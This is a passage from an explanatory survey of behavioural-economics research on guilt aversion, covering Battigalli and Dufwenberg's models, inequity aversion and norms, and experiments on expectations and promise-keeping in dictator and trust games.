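Before play, player 2 expects her plan to disappoint player 1 by some amount, counting only the disappointment she could prevent. After play, player 1 estimates that amount from what he has seen. His estimate is his blame, and her utility is her material payoff minus θ times the blame. Her utility therefore depends on what he believes about her belief about his original expectation. She can't observe his blame, so she has to choose based on her belief about it, which adds another level of beliefs.

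In the ordinary trust minigame, the two kinds of guilt can have the same effect. Player 1 gets nothing only if player 2 grabs, so he knows whom to blame. Battigalli and Dufwenberg change this with a hidden-action game, meaning one where player 1 doesn't always learn what player 2 did:

- If player 1 takes the safe payoff, each player gets 5.
- If he trusts her and she grabs, he gets 0 and she gets 14.
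- If he trusts her and she shares, she gets 10. He gets 12 with probability 5/6 and 0 with probability 1/6, for an average of 10.

If player 1 gets 0, nobody tells him whether player 2 grabbed or he was unlucky.

Suppose he was certain she would share, so he expected 10, and she knows this. With simple guilt, grabbing is worth 14 − 10θ to her. Sharing is worth 10 − (1/6)·10θ, because bad luck may still leave him with nothing. She shares if θ is above 0.48, slightly higher than the threshold of 0.4 in the original game with the same expectation.

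With guilt from blame, if player 1 is certain that player 2 will share, she grabs however high θ is. When he sees his 0, he is still certain that she shared, so he attributes it to bad luck and doesn't blame her. Grabbing gives her 14 with no guilt, compared with 10 from sharing. There is therefore no equilibrium in which player 1 always trusts and player 2 always shares.

Grabbing is riskier for her if he has some doubt that she will share. If he thought the chance of sharing was 90%, getting 0 would make him think there was a 40% chance that she had grabbed. If he thought the chance of sharing was 50%, that figure would be about 86%. If he were told what she chose, she could not hide grabbing, and the two kinds of guilt would again work similarly.

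Another player can also provide cover. In *Guilt in Games*, Cleo has 2 dollars, and Ann and Bob decide at the same time whether to steal from her. A lone thief gets 2 dollars, two thieves get 1 each, and Cleo is left with nothing either way. If she expects neither to steal, then with simple guilt, stealing alone is worth 2 − 2θ, so both abstain if θ is above 1.

Guilt from blame depends on whom Cleo suspects, and she sees only that her money is gone. She has to divide her suspicion between Ann and Bob, since one unexpected theft is far more likely than two. At least one of them therefore faces no more than half the suspicion, and stealing is worth at least 2 − θ to that person. So both can abstain in equilibrium only if θ is at least 2. When θ is between 1 and 2, simple guilt is enough to protect Cleo's money, but guilt from blame is not.

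### Inequality and internalized norms

Inequity aversion can also make player 2 share. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, grabbing puts her 14 ahead and is worth 14 − 14β to her, so she shares if β is above 2/7, or about 0.29, regardless of what player 1 expected. By contrast, a passenger who feels only simple guilt leaves no tip for a driver who expects nothing, even if she is rich and he is poor.

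An internalized norm is harder to distinguish from guilt. Suppose a passenger believes that the proper tip is n dollars and loses φ (the Greek letter phi) units of utility for each dollar below it. Her utility is

(M − t) − φ·max(n − t, 0).

This is the taxi formula with n in place of the driver's expectation, τ. If drivers usually expect the customary tip, n and τ are the same number, so data on ordinary tips cannot separate the two motives. Cartwright (2019), in *A survey of belief-based guilt aversion in trust and dictator games*, compares guilt aversion with a model of this general kind. He concludes that the experiments up to then were consistent with guilt aversion but that the two models were difficult to tell apart.

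The predictions differ when an expectation departs from the norm. Suppose a driver has met many stingy tourists and expects only 2 dollars, while the passenger thinks 5 is right. If both θ and φ are above 1, guilt leads to a tip of 2 dollars and the norm to 5.

She might also care about what the driver thinks she ought to give. D'Adda, Dufwenberg, Passarelli and Tabellini have modelled this motive. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe it as similar to guilt but outside their framework, because it involves beliefs about what people should do instead of what they will do. People use "letting someone down" for both cases, so an experimenter who asks players what others "expect" of them should specify which kind of belief the question is about.

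### Shame, and guilt as psychologists describe it

Psychologists often distinguish guilt from shame as the encyclopedia entry *Guilt* (2014) does, describing guilt as a negative evaluation of something one did and shame as a negative evaluation of oneself. On this definition, both of the economists' formulas are about guilt, even though guilt from blame may sound more like shame because it depends on what others find out. In both formulas, the loss of utility comes from a particular action and the disappointment it causes. A formula for shame would need to include the player's opinion of her own character.

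The same entry describes guilt more broadly than the formulas do. People can feel guilty about private misdeeds, and even about wrongs committed by someone close to them. Simple guilt arises only when another person gets less than he expected, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg exclude guilt for what others do.

Their starting point was a 1994 article by the psychologists Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton, who traced guilt mainly to hurting someone you have a relationship with. The psychologists' account included failing to live up to that person's expectations, and the economists turned this part into a formula. The formula leaves out harm that the victim expected, so a bully feels no simple guilt about taking lunch money his victim expected to lose. It also doesn't require a relationship, so economists can apply it to strangers who meet once in a laboratory, where the psychologists' account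 gives less reason to expect strong guilt.

According to Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt*, guilt also encourages people who have hurt someone to learn from their mistakes and make amends, while the anticipation of guilt discourages people from doing harm in the first place. The economists' formulas represent only anticipated guilt. In an earlier version of their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge that this may be too restrictive because it leaves out the urge to repair the damage.

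The guilt a player anticipates may be all that matters for predicting a single choice, and she need never feel it. Suppose player 2 is sure that player 1 expected 10. If θ = 1, she shares, he gets what he expected, and she feels no guilt. If θ = 0.3, she grabs, because the extra 4 dollars outweigh the guilt of 3 that she suffers. The less guilt-prone player is therefore the one who ends up feeling guilty. If many such players filled in a questionnaire after the game, those with θ just below 0.4 would report the most guilt, and those with the highest θ would report none.

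## Experiments on whether people act on what they think others expect

### Asking people to guess what others expect

The first experimenters to test guilt aversion had people play a game for money and asked them what they thought the other player expected. This was easier than the most direct test, which is to vary only the expectation.

Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000), in *Measuring Beliefs in an Experimental Lost Wallet Game*, used a game that resembles returning a lost wallet to an owner who chooses the reward. Player 1 can keep x guilders, which ends the game and leaves player 2 with nothing, or give them up and let player 2 divide 20 guilders between the two of them. In the working-paper version, *Efficiency, Reciprocity and Expectations in an Experimental Game*, x was 4, 7, 10, 13 or 16, and player 2 gave player 1 about 6 guilders on average.

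Player 2's gift rose with her second-order belief, which fits guilt aversion. But the gift did not rise with x, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. Someone who gives up 16 guilders seems to expect at least 16 back, so by the forward-induction argument, a guilt-prone player 2 should give him more than she would give someone who gave up only 4. However, many people who gave up x expected less than x back, so player 2 would often have been wrong to infer that they expected at least x.

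Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, found a similar link between beliefs and behaviour in the hidden-action game, where player 1 can't always tell whether a bad outcome came from player 2 grabbing or from bad luck. In a treatment where the players could not communicate, player 2s who shared thought, on average, that player 1 expected 54.2% of people in their position to share, while those who grabbed put the figure at 39.6%.

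### The false consensus effect

Charness and Dufwenberg mentioned another possible explanation for these correlations. People tend to assume that others think or act as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A generous person may therefore believe that most people are generous and that everyone expects generosity. Her behaviour then explains her second-order belief, instead of the other way round.

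Suppose half of all dictators give $5 out of $10, the other half give nothing, and none care what recipients expect. Each generous dictator thinks that 70% of dictators are generous and that recipients know this, so she guesses that her recipient expects $3.50. Each selfish dictator thinks that only 30% are generous and guesses $1.50. An experimenter who compares gifts with guesses will find a perfect correlation, even though changing a dictator's guess would not change her gift.

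### Showing people the other player's guess

In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2007, published in a journal in 2010), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues avoided this problem with belief disclosure. They asked one player what he expected and showed his answer to the other player before she chose. Her second-order belief (what she thought he expected) therefore came from his answer and not from her own character.

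Their first experiment was a dictator game with 84 pairs of students at the Stockholm School of Economics. Each dictator had 120 Swedish kronor, about 15 dollars at the time. The recipients first guessed how much dictators would give on average, and the closest guess won 100 kronor. Each dictator then received an envelope with six 20-kronor notes and her recipient's guess. She read the guess, went behind a screen and decided how many notes to leave in the envelope. Nobody, including the experimenters, could find out what a particular dictator gave.

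The recipients didn't know that anyone would see their guesses. If they had known, they could have exaggerated them to make the dictator feel guilty. The experimenters told the dictators that the recipients didn't know, so the dictators had no reason to dismiss a high guess as a trick.

Ellingsen and colleagues also ran two trust games at the University of Bergen. In one, player 1 could send 50 Norwegian kroner, player 2 received five times that amount (250 kroner), and player 2 chose how much to return. The other was the hidden-action game, with Charness and Dufwenberg's payoffs converted to kroner. In both games, player 2 saw player 1's guess about what people in player 2's position would do. The intervals in the table were calculated from the correlations and the numbers of pairs using the standard formula.

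| Game | Pairs | Average guess | What people did | Correlation between guess and choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | 32% of the money | Gave 24% | −0.075 | −0.28 to 0.14 |
| Trust game | 88 | 41% returned | Returned 43% | 0.085 | −0.13 to 0.29 |
| Hidden-action game | 44 | 43% will share | 61% shared | −0.071 | −0.36 to 0.23 |

All three correlations are close to zero. In the hidden-action game, the players who shared had seen an average guess of 41.6%, while those who grabbed had seen 45.7%. This is the opposite of Charness and Dufwenberg's pattern, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that guilt aversion has at most a small effect among Scandinavian students, and that the false consensus effect may explain the earlier correlations.

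The experiments make a strong average effect of expectations unlikely, especially in the dictator game, though the intervals include modest positive correlations. They are weaker evidence about individuals, because each dictator saw one guess and made one choice, so we can't tell what she would have done after seeing a different guess.

### Did the procedure make people suspicious?

In *Surprising Gifts*, Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015) raised a concern about how Ellingsen and colleagues withheld information. A dictator who learns that the experimenters kept something from the recipients may wonder whether they are also keeping something from her. She might then stop trusting the instructions, and her choice would be weak evidence of her preferences.

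Khalmetski and colleagues used the same procedure in their own first two experiments to compare the results directly. They then ran two more in which everyone had the same information at every stage about who would see what. Recipients decided for themselves whether to disclose their beliefs, and the design ensured that they had not distorted them to influence the dictator. These experiments reproduced all the central results of the first two, so suspicion is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak average response.

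### Opposite reactions that cancel out

Khalmetski and colleagues had a better explanation, which is that some people may enjoy exceeding expectations. They can exceed a low expectation by more than a high one, so they may give more to a recipient who expects little than to one who expects a lot. In a group that also includes guilt-averse people, a higher expectation raises some gifts and lowers others, so the average may hardly change.

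Their model adds a reward for pleasant surprises to the guilt formula. It also compares the gift with every amount that the recipient thought possible, not just with his average expectation. Let σ (the Greek letter sigma) be the utility that a dictator gets from each dollar by which she exceeds an amount he had in mind, and let θ be her guilt sensitivity, as before. If H is the probability he gave to receiving less than her current gift, the emotional value of giving one more dollar is

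σ·H + θ·(1 − H).

Suppose she is thinking of giving 4 dollars, and giving another dollar would cost her 1 unit of utility. She cares mostly about pleasant surprises, with σ = 1.5 and θ = 0.25. If the recipient thought there was an 80% chance of getting less than 4 dollars, giving another dollar is worth 1.5·0.8 + 0.25·0.2 = 1.25 to her, so she gives more. If he thought the chance was only 20%, it is worth 0.5, so she doesn't. With θ = 1.5 and σ = 0.25, the two values are swapped, and she gives the extra dollar only if he thought the chance was 20%.

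To test whether people differ in this way, Khalmetski and colleagues needed to see how each dictator would respond to several expectations. They ran a dictator game in a classroom at the University of Frankfurt, with 14 euros per pair. Each of the 191 dictators filled in a form, choosing 19 gifts, one for each guess the recipient might have made, with the guesses listed in steps of 50 cents. The experimenters paid out the gift chosen for the recipient's actual guess. Economists now often call this the menu method.

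A dictator who cares only about how much money each person ends up with should write the same number all 19 times. The 2013 working paper reports that 77% of dictators changed their gift at least once, and that for 54% the gift was significantly correlated with the guess. When Khalmetski and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of random choices, the share with a significant correlation averaged 3.7% and never went above 9.4%.

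Among the dictators whose giving correlated significantly with the recipient's expectations, 70% (about 38% of all dictators) gave more when the recipient expected more, as guilt aversion predicts. The other 30% (about 16% of all dictators) gave less. These negative responses were concentrated among large gifts, as the model predicts for people who want to exceed expectations.

Yet across the pairs that actually received money, the correlation between gift and guess was −0.017, about as close to zero as in Stockholm. This was partly due to how people happened to be matched, since the average correlation over 10,000 alternative random pairings was 0.10. But an experiment with one choice per dictator would need nearly 800 pairs to detect a correlation of 0.10 reliably, and Stockholm had 84. Its near-zero result is thus compatible with a population in which about half of the people respond to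 expectations.

The Frankfurt data also support Ellingsen and colleagues on the false consensus effect. After making their choices, the dictators guessed what recipients had expected on average. The correlation between a dictator's guess and the gift she had listed for that guess was a substantial 0.438, while the same dictators' gifts had almost no correlation with what recipients actually expected. This difference is a good reason to distrust any study of guilt aversion that relies on self-reported beliefs alone.

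The menu method has its own weakness, because a form with 19 lines for 19 guesses practically encourages people to vary their answers. This might explain some of the positive correlations, but it's harder to explain the negative ones by saying that people wanted to please the experimenter. In their second experiment, Khalmetski and colleagues had each dictator make just one choice after seeing the recipient's guess, and varied whether the recipient would learn that she had seen it. Their model predicts smaller gifts when the recipient wouldn't learn this, and that is what they found. But a dictator might respond this way because she cares what the recipient thinks of her, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people varied their gifts because of the menu.

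### Expectations that seem unreasonable

Battigalli and Dufwenberg conceded that a passenger might not feel guilty toward a driver who expects her whole wallet. Experimenters have found something similar. In three studies summarized in *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games* (Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval, 2023), people shared most when they thought the other player had moderate expectations, and less when they thought the other player expected very little or a great deal (Khalmetski, 2016; Balafoutas and Fornwagner, 2017; Danilov and colleagues, 2021). Other experimenters found more guilt-averse behaviour when player 2 considered player 1's expectations legitimate.

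A real response can also disappear from an average when it changes direction. If gifts rise as the expectation goes from low to moderate and then fall as it becomes high, the correlation over the whole range may be close to zero. The simple-guilt formula predicts the rise but not the fall.

Attanasi and colleagues also discuss Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens (2017), who studied both a dictator game and a trust game. In the trust game, Bellemare and colleagues got similar results whether people chose from a menu of expectations or made one choice. This is some reassurance about the menu method, at least for trust games.

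### An experiment that finds mostly guilt

Attanasi and colleagues used the menu method to compare guilt with inequity aversion. Their 288 participants, mostly students in Lyon, played four trust games in groups of three. Players 1, 2 and 3 start with 170, 100 and 30 units, with 10 units worth a euro. Player 1 decides whether to send 25 units to player 2. The units come from player 1's own money in two of the games and from player 3's in the other two. Player 2 either passes on all 25 units or passes on 5 and keeps 20. Whatever she passes on is doubled and goes to player 1 in two of the games and to player 3 in the others.

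| Game | Who pays the 25 units | Who benefits | Payoffs if player 2 keeps 20 | Payoffs if she passes on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Player 1 | Player 1 | 155, 120, 30 | 195, 100, 30 |
| Exploitation | Player 3 | Player 1 | 180, 120, 5 | 220, 100, 5 |
| Donation | Player 1 | Player 3 | 145, 120, 40 | 145, 100, 80 |
| Reversed investment | Player 3 | Player 3 | 170, 120, 15 | 170, 100, 55 |

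Player 2 made four choices in each game, one for each expectation that another player might hold. That player might expect none, one, two or all of three randomly chosen player 2s to pass on everything. If p is the expected proportion, keeping the 20 units leaves the beneficiary 40·p short of the expected amount. A guilt-prone player 2 passes on everything if θ·40·p is above 20, that is, if θ·p is above one half. With θ = 1, she keeps the money when p is 0 or 1/3 and passes it on when p is 2/3 or 1.

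On average across the games, 26% of those in player 2's role switched from keeping the money to passing it on as the expectation rose, a pattern Attanasi and colleagues classify as guilt-averse. Another 57% always kept the money, 6% switched in the opposite direction and 6% had no clear pattern. Only about 5% always passed everything on, which Attanasi and colleagues interpret as inequity aversion. By this count, guilt-averse players made up 60% of those who did not always keep the money.

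However, the games are much better at detecting guilt than inequity aversion. In the investment game, passing on everything reduces player 2's lead over player 3 from 90 to 70 but puts her 95 behind player 1 instead of 35. An inequity-averse player 2 therefore keeps the money and looks selfish. The exploitation game has the same problem.

In the other two games, passing on everything helps the poorest player, so inequity aversion could in principle lead someone to do it. With the version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula that Attanasi and colleagues use, she does so if

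60·β > 20 + 20·α.

Since α is at least as large as β, this requires β to be above one half, and Attanasi and colleagues note that such people are rare. The 5% figure therefore leaves out people with a milder dislike of inequality. Player 2 was also more likely to keep the money every time in the two games where passing it on would have helped the richest player, which suggests that inequality affected more than 5% of players. The 57% may also include people with mild guilt, since anyone with θ below one half always keeps the money.

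The strangest result is that onlookers' expectations also mattered. About half of those in player 2's role saw the possible expectations of player 1, and the others saw those of player 3, the onlooker. In the investment game, player 2 became more likely to pass on everything as player 3's expectation rose, and the effect was about as strong as it was for player 1's expectation. Simple guilt can't explain this, because player 3 has 30 units whatever player 2 does.

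Attanasi and colleagues suggest that people feel guilty whenever they fall short of what someone expects them to do, even if the money would have gone to someone else. They ran a follow-up to check that player 2 wasn't using player 3's expectation to guess player 1's, and the results were similar. But a player might also treat anyone's expectation as a hint about the right thing to do. She would then respond to an onlooker's expectation without feeling that she had let that person down.

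### An experiment that finds mostly inequity aversion

In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2024) changed the payoffs rather than expectations, in a way that should make guilt-averse people share more and inequity-averse people share less. The experiment, published in 2026, had 128 participants at Bocconi University in Milan. They played a version of the trust minigame for eight rounds, each time with a different partner. Half played the standard version, and the other half played one with all of player 1's payoffs doubled.

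| Outcome | Standard payoffs in euros (player 1, player 2) | Doubled stakes (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes the safe payoff | 4, 4 | 8, 4 |
| Player 2 shares | 8, 8 | 16, 8 |
| Player 2 grabs | 0, 11 | 0, 11 |

In both versions, grabbing gives player 2 an extra 3 euros. If player 1 thought the chance of sharing was p, grabbing leaves him with 8·p euros less than he expected in the standard version and 16·p euros less when the stakes are doubled. For any p, guilt is therefore a stronger reason to share when the stakes are higher.

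Inequity aversion predicts the opposite. In the standard version, sharing makes the players equal, and an inequity-averse player 2 shares if β is above 3/11, or about 0.27. With doubled stakes, sharing leaves her 8 euros behind. She then compares 8 − 8·α from sharing with 11 − 11·β from grabbing, so she needs a much higher β to share.

Player 2 shared 44.1% of the time with the standard payoffs but only 20.3% with doubled stakes. Player 1 seemed to anticipate this, because trust fell from 34.4% to 14.1%. Stringhi concludes that inequity aversion was the main reason people shared.

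The direction of the change is strong evidence against guilt as the main motive in this game, but Fehr and Schmidt's model doesn't fit perfectly either. If α is at least as large as β, as they assume, sharing with doubled stakes requires a β above 1, which they rule out. Their model therefore predicts that nobody would share, but people did so a fifth of the time. Those who shared may have been altruistic, mistaken, prone to guilt or not very bothered by having less than others.

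Players' reported beliefs make the test of guilt less clear-cut. Player 2's average second-order belief about the chance of sharing fell from 0.35 in the standard version to 0.20 with doubled stakes. Multiplying these beliefs by the amount that sharing would bring player 1 gives expected payoffs of 2.80 and 3.20 euros. On these figures, player 1 had only slightly more to lose from being let down, so guilt would predict little change in sharing, not a large increase.

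Stringhi's prediction of an increase relies on forward induction, meaning that player 2 should infer from player 1's trust that he thinks the chance of sharing is at least one half. We cannot tell from the reported beliefs whether she made this inference, because the question was about player 1's estimate in general, not his estimate if he chose to trust.

The first-round results are harder to reconcile with guilt aversion. In that round, second-order beliefs were 0.37 in the standard version and 0.29 with doubled stakes, which imply expected payoffs of 2.97 and 4.68 euros. Player 2 thus thought player 1 expected substantially more money with doubled stakes, yet only 16% shared, compared with 44% in the standard version. Each group had only 32 people, but the gap was about as large in later rounds.

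Stringhi also found a correlation of 0.45 between second-order beliefs and sharing, almost the same as the figure for self-reported beliefs in Frankfurt. Stringhi acknowledges that the design is not well suited to studying this correlation, because the players formed these beliefs themselves. The Frankfurt result has the same weakness. Earlier economists might still have taken Stringhi's correlation as evidence of guilt.

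Stringhi (2026) also classifies the 64 people in player 2's role by their pattern of behaviour. One was classified as guilt-averse and nine as inequity-averse, while 25 always grabbed. In Lyon, by contrast, players classified as guilt-averse outnumbered those classified as inequity-averse by five to one.

### Can both results be right?

The two experiments tested different things. In Lyon, Attanasi and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed and varied the expectation to see who responds to expectations. Their design could show little inequity aversion because no choice made any two players equal, and in two games the money went to someone already richer. In Milan, Stringhi used a game where sharing could produce perfect equality and varied the payoffs, which changed people's expectations only as a side effect.

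One person could behave in both ways. Suppose a player 2 in Milan has α = β = 0.3 and θ = 0.2. In the standard version, sharing is worth 8 to her and grabbing is worth 11 − 3.3 − 1.6·p, which is at most 7.7, so she always shares. With doubled stakes, sharing is worth 8 − 2.4 = 5.6 and grabbing is worth 7.7 − 3.2·p. She now shares only if she thinks player 1 put the chance of her sharing above about 66%.

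If she thinks he saw a 50% chance that she would share, she switches from sharing to grabbing when the stakes double, as many people did in Milan. If an experimenter asked what she would do in the doubled-stakes game for different levels of his expectation, she would grab when it was low and share when it was high. Attanasi and colleagues would then classify her as guilt-averse.

The results are therefore compatible, although neither study fairly compares the two motives. A better test would vary the expectation and the inequality separately in the same game. For now, the Lyon and Frankfurt experiments are better evidence that some people respond to expectations, while the Milan experiment is better evidence that this response can be weaker than a dislike of getting less than others.

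### Guilt or an internalized norm?

Cartwright's alternative to guilt aversion, that people follow an internalized norm, can explain a surprising amount of this evidence. If someone who follows such a norm assumes that others share her standards, she will think that recipients expect about what she gives. Her guesses will then be correlated with her behaviour, but a stranger's actual expectations will not. Ellingsen and colleagues found this pattern when they told participants what recipients actually expected instead of asking them to guess.

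The norm might also be to share when this leaves people with equal amounts. Sharing would then be the right thing to do in the standard version of Stringhi's game but not when it leaves player 1 with twice as much as player 2. Such a norm would be hard to distinguish from inequity aversion.

A fixed norm can't explain why 54% of the Frankfurt dictators systematically changed their gifts when only the recipient's guess changed. But these dictators may have been unsure what was proper. Someone who learns that a recipient expects 6 euros might conclude that decent people give 6 euros. This would explain why players in Lyon responded to the expectations of onlookers who had nothing at stake, and perhaps why people ignore expectations that seem outrageous. It would not explain why some dictators gave less when the recipient expected more.

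An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing what recipients expect without telling dictators anything new about the norm. Suppose a random draw decides which recipients hear about an unusually generous group of dictators, and each dictator knows whether his recipient heard and how much people usually give. Recipients who heard would expect more and be disappointed by an average gift, so a guilt-averse dictator should give them more. A dictator who uses expectations only to learn what is proper should treat all recipients alike.

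### Brain scans, questionnaires and a study of 20 countries

Some researchers have looked for signs of guilt in brain activity as well as in people's choices. Chang, Smith, Dufwenberg and Sanfey (2011), in *Triangulating the Neural, Psychological, and Economic Bases of Guilt Aversion*, scanned people's brains while they decided whether to honour a partner's trust. When people behaved as the guilt model predicts, several areas were more active, including the insula. When they kept more money for themselves, the more active areas included the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the brain's reward system. But the insula is active in many kinds of unpleasant situation, possibly including breaking one's own rule, so scans like these can't distinguish guilt from an internalized norm.

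Personality measures give mixed results. Gong and colleagues (2019) linked stronger psychopathic traits to weaker guilt aversion and less trustworthy behaviour. The Lyon participants rated how easily they feel guilty on a scale from 0 to 10. In four of the eight combinations of game and onlooker, participants were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass on everything for each extra point on the scale, but the evidence was mostly weak. The other four showed no reliable link. Attanasi and colleagues cite Bellemare and colleagues (2019) on the difficulty of connecting guilt aversion in economic games with psychologists' questionnaires. Such questionnaires may cover guilt about many kinds of wrongdoing, whereas the games measure only the response to one person's expectation.

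The same difference in meaning matters for the largest recent study, *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran an experiment with 7,978 participants to find out whether people are generous because of guilt and internalized norms or because of shame and concern for their reputation, and they favour guilt. Shaul Shalvi, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Amsterdam's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* (2025) that people behave more selfishly when they can ignore the harm they do to others. This is guilt about knowingly causing harm, so the study supports the broader psychological idea of guilt in many countries but does not test whether people give more when others expect more.

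## Why people keep promises

A promise is the most direct way to raise someone's expectations. In the trust minigame, player 2 might promise to share before player 1 decides whether to trust her. If both players care only about money, her promise changes nothing, because she will grab anyway and he knows it. In experiments, though, people make such promises, believe them and often keep them, even when they are anonymous and nobody can punish a broken promise.

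### Two explanations

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, distinguishes two explanations. On the expectation account, people keep promises because of guilt aversion. The recipient expects more after hearing the promise, and the person who made it would feel guilty about disappointing the recipient. On the commitment account, people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects.

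A single condition can represent both. Suppose player 2 has promised to share, and let c be the utility she would lose by breaking her word. Grabbing would bring her an extra 4, so she shares if

c + θ·E > 4,

where E is the payoff she thinks player 1 expects. The expectation account sets c at zero, and the commitment account sets θ at zero. A real person could have some of each.

Suppose a player's promise raises E, the amount her partner expects to receive, from 5 to 9. If she minds only letting her partner down (θ = 0.5, c = 0), her guilt from grabbing rises from 2.5 to 4.5, so she shares only because of the promise. The same is true if she minds only breaking her word (θ = 0, c = 5). To tell the two motives apart, an experimenter has to separate the promise from the expectation.

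| Situation | Expectation account | Commitment account |
|---|---|---|
| She promised, but she knows he still expects little | She grabs | She shares |
| She promised him nothing, but he expects a lot because of someone else's promise | She shares | She grabs |

Vanberg points out that people may feel guilty about breaking a promise under either account. The accounts differ on whether the guilt comes from leaving the other person with a worse result than he expected or from breaching an obligation to him.

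### Free-form and pre-written promises

The expectation account comes from Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises and Partnership* (2006). In one treatment, player 2 could write player 1 any message before the hidden-action game, in which bad luck can leave him with nothing even if she shares.

In *Broken Promises* (2008, published in 2010), Charness and Dufwenberg replaced the free-form message with a choice between two sheets of paper, one with a printed promise to share and the other blank.

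| | No messages | Printed promise or blank sheet | Free-form message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 trusts | 56% | 52% | 74% |
| Player 2 shares | 44% | 58% | 67% |
| Player 1 trusts and player 2 shares | 25% | 29% | 50% |

Free-form messages doubled the rate of cooperation, while printed promises barely changed it. The simplest commitment account, in which people are equally averse to breaking a promise whoever chose the words, has difficulty explaining this difference. The expectation account can explain it if people don't take a printed promise seriously. But it didn't predict the difference, as Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge, and it could also have explained the result if printed promises had increased cooperation.

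The evidence about player 2 is weaker than it looks in the bottom row of the table. Fewer than 50 people played that role in each treatment, so a sharing rate of 58% is not clearly different from 44% or 67%. The instructions for the printed version also included an extra line saying the promise was not binding, which may have weakened the promise.

In *Moral Emotions and Partnership*, Bracht and Regner (2011) found that pre-written promises can increase sharing. They ran the same game with 384 students in Jena. Without messages, 35% of player 1s trusted and 37% of player 2s shared. In another treatment, player 2 had to complete a sentence about what she intended to do. Ninety of 96 people promised to share, and 64% of them did. When people could write their own messages, 57 of 96 promised to share and 74% of them did, close to the 75% in Charness and Dufwenberg's original experiment. The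 difference between 64% and 74% could easily be due to chance, although player 1s trusted free-form promises more.

Little of the effect of pre-written promises in Jena can have come from trustworthy people being more willing to make them, because nearly everyone made one. Even if the six people who didn't promise all grabbed, 60% of the whole group shared, compared with 37% when there were no messages.

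People might also keep promises to impress the experimenter. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the 2006 experiment with a double-blind procedure, meant to rule out concern about what an outsider would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

### Promises made by someone else

In all these experiments, a promise could raise player 1's expectation and commit player 2 at the same time. Vanberg separated these two effects by switching partners. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs, each sending two short messages. The computer then chose one member of each pair as the dictator, who would make player 2's choice from the hidden-action game.

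Before the dictators chose, the computer gave half of them a new recipient, who had chatted with someone else. These dictators knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier chat. The recipients did not know whether they had a new partner. A recipient's expectation could therefore depend on the promise he had received, but not on whether the person who made it was still his dictator.

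If only expectations matter, a dictator should treat a recipient who received someone else's promise just like one who received her own. Vanberg found a large difference among dictators who had made a promise:

| Who had promised the recipient that they would share | Dictator's average second-order belief (0 to 1) | Dictators who shared |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator herself | 0.80 | 73% |
| Someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
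| Nobody | 0.62 | 52% |

Two comparisons in the table favour the commitment account. Sharing falls by 19 percentage points between the first two rows, although the dictators' beliefs about what recipients expected hardly differ. Between the last two rows, those beliefs fall substantially, but sharing hardly changes.

But Vanberg did not vary the expectations of recipients who were still paired with the person who had made them a promise. His results are strong evidence that an expectation created by someone else had little effect in this game, but they leave open whether a dictator who has made a promise also cares how much the recipient is counting on it.

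### Changing the expectation after the promise

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, addressed this question by keeping the promise fixed and changing the expectation afterwards. They recruited 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, for a game with the following steps:

1. Player 2 can send player 1 a free-form message.
2. Player 1 either leaves, which gives each player 2 dollars, or stays.
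3. The computer selects a reliable or an unreliable random device and tells both players which one it is. Player 2 will be able to give him money with probability 5/6 if the device is reliable and 1/6 if it is not.
4. Player 2 alone learns whether she can give. If she can't, she keeps 14 dollars and he gets nothing.
5. If she can, she gives him 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 dollars. Every 3 dollars he receives costs her 1 dollar.

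Suppose player 1 is sure that player 2 will give him 12 dollars if she can. He then expects 10 dollars on average with the reliable device but only 2 with the unreliable one. Once she knows that she can give, her promise, her options and the payoffs are the same in both cases, and only his expectation differs. If she doesn't give, she can't blame the device, because he learns at the end whether she could have given.

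Players who made a promise gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. This difference was statistically significant, and the commitment account alone doesn't explain it. For players who made no promise, the difference was not significant.

The effect was small, though. Players who had promised thought player 1 expected 7.18 dollars with the reliable device and 1.28 with the unreliable one. The perceived expectation therefore rose by 5.90 dollars and the gift by 0.60, or about 10 cents per dollar. (They greatly overestimated what player 1 expected, which was really 3.40 and 0.58 dollars.)

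The amount they gave with the unreliable device is even harder to explain with the expectation account. A player who feels only simple guilt has no reason to give more than she thinks the other person expects. Yet these players gave $6.48 to someone they thought expected $1.28. Most of that gift must have come from another motive, such as altruism, fairness or commitment.

A different kind of guilt could also explain it. Ederer and Stremitzer note that player 2 might care whether player 1 expects her to keep her promise if she can, rather than how much money he expects on average. The device need not affect that expectation. But this kind of guilt would be very hard to distinguish from commitment in their experiment.

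Another weakness of the experiment is that everyone made a choice for each device, and seeing the two cases together may have encouraged people to answer them differently. Ederer and Stremitzer cite a 2016 experiment by Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer that compared separate groups and found similar results.

### Conditional guilt aversion

Ederer and Stremitzer suggest that expectations matter mainly when one's own promise supports them. They call this conditional guilt aversion. In the version they use for their estimates, player 2's utility is

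π₂ − m·(θ/2)·[max(E − π₁, 0)]²,

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' material payoffs, and E is what she thinks player 1 expects once he knows which device they are using. The new term, m, is 1 if she has made him a promise and 0 if she hasn't. Squaring the shortfall makes large disappointments disproportionately painful. This helps to explain why many people gave intermediate amounts, since with the ordinary guilt formula she would either meet the expectation in full or give nothing.

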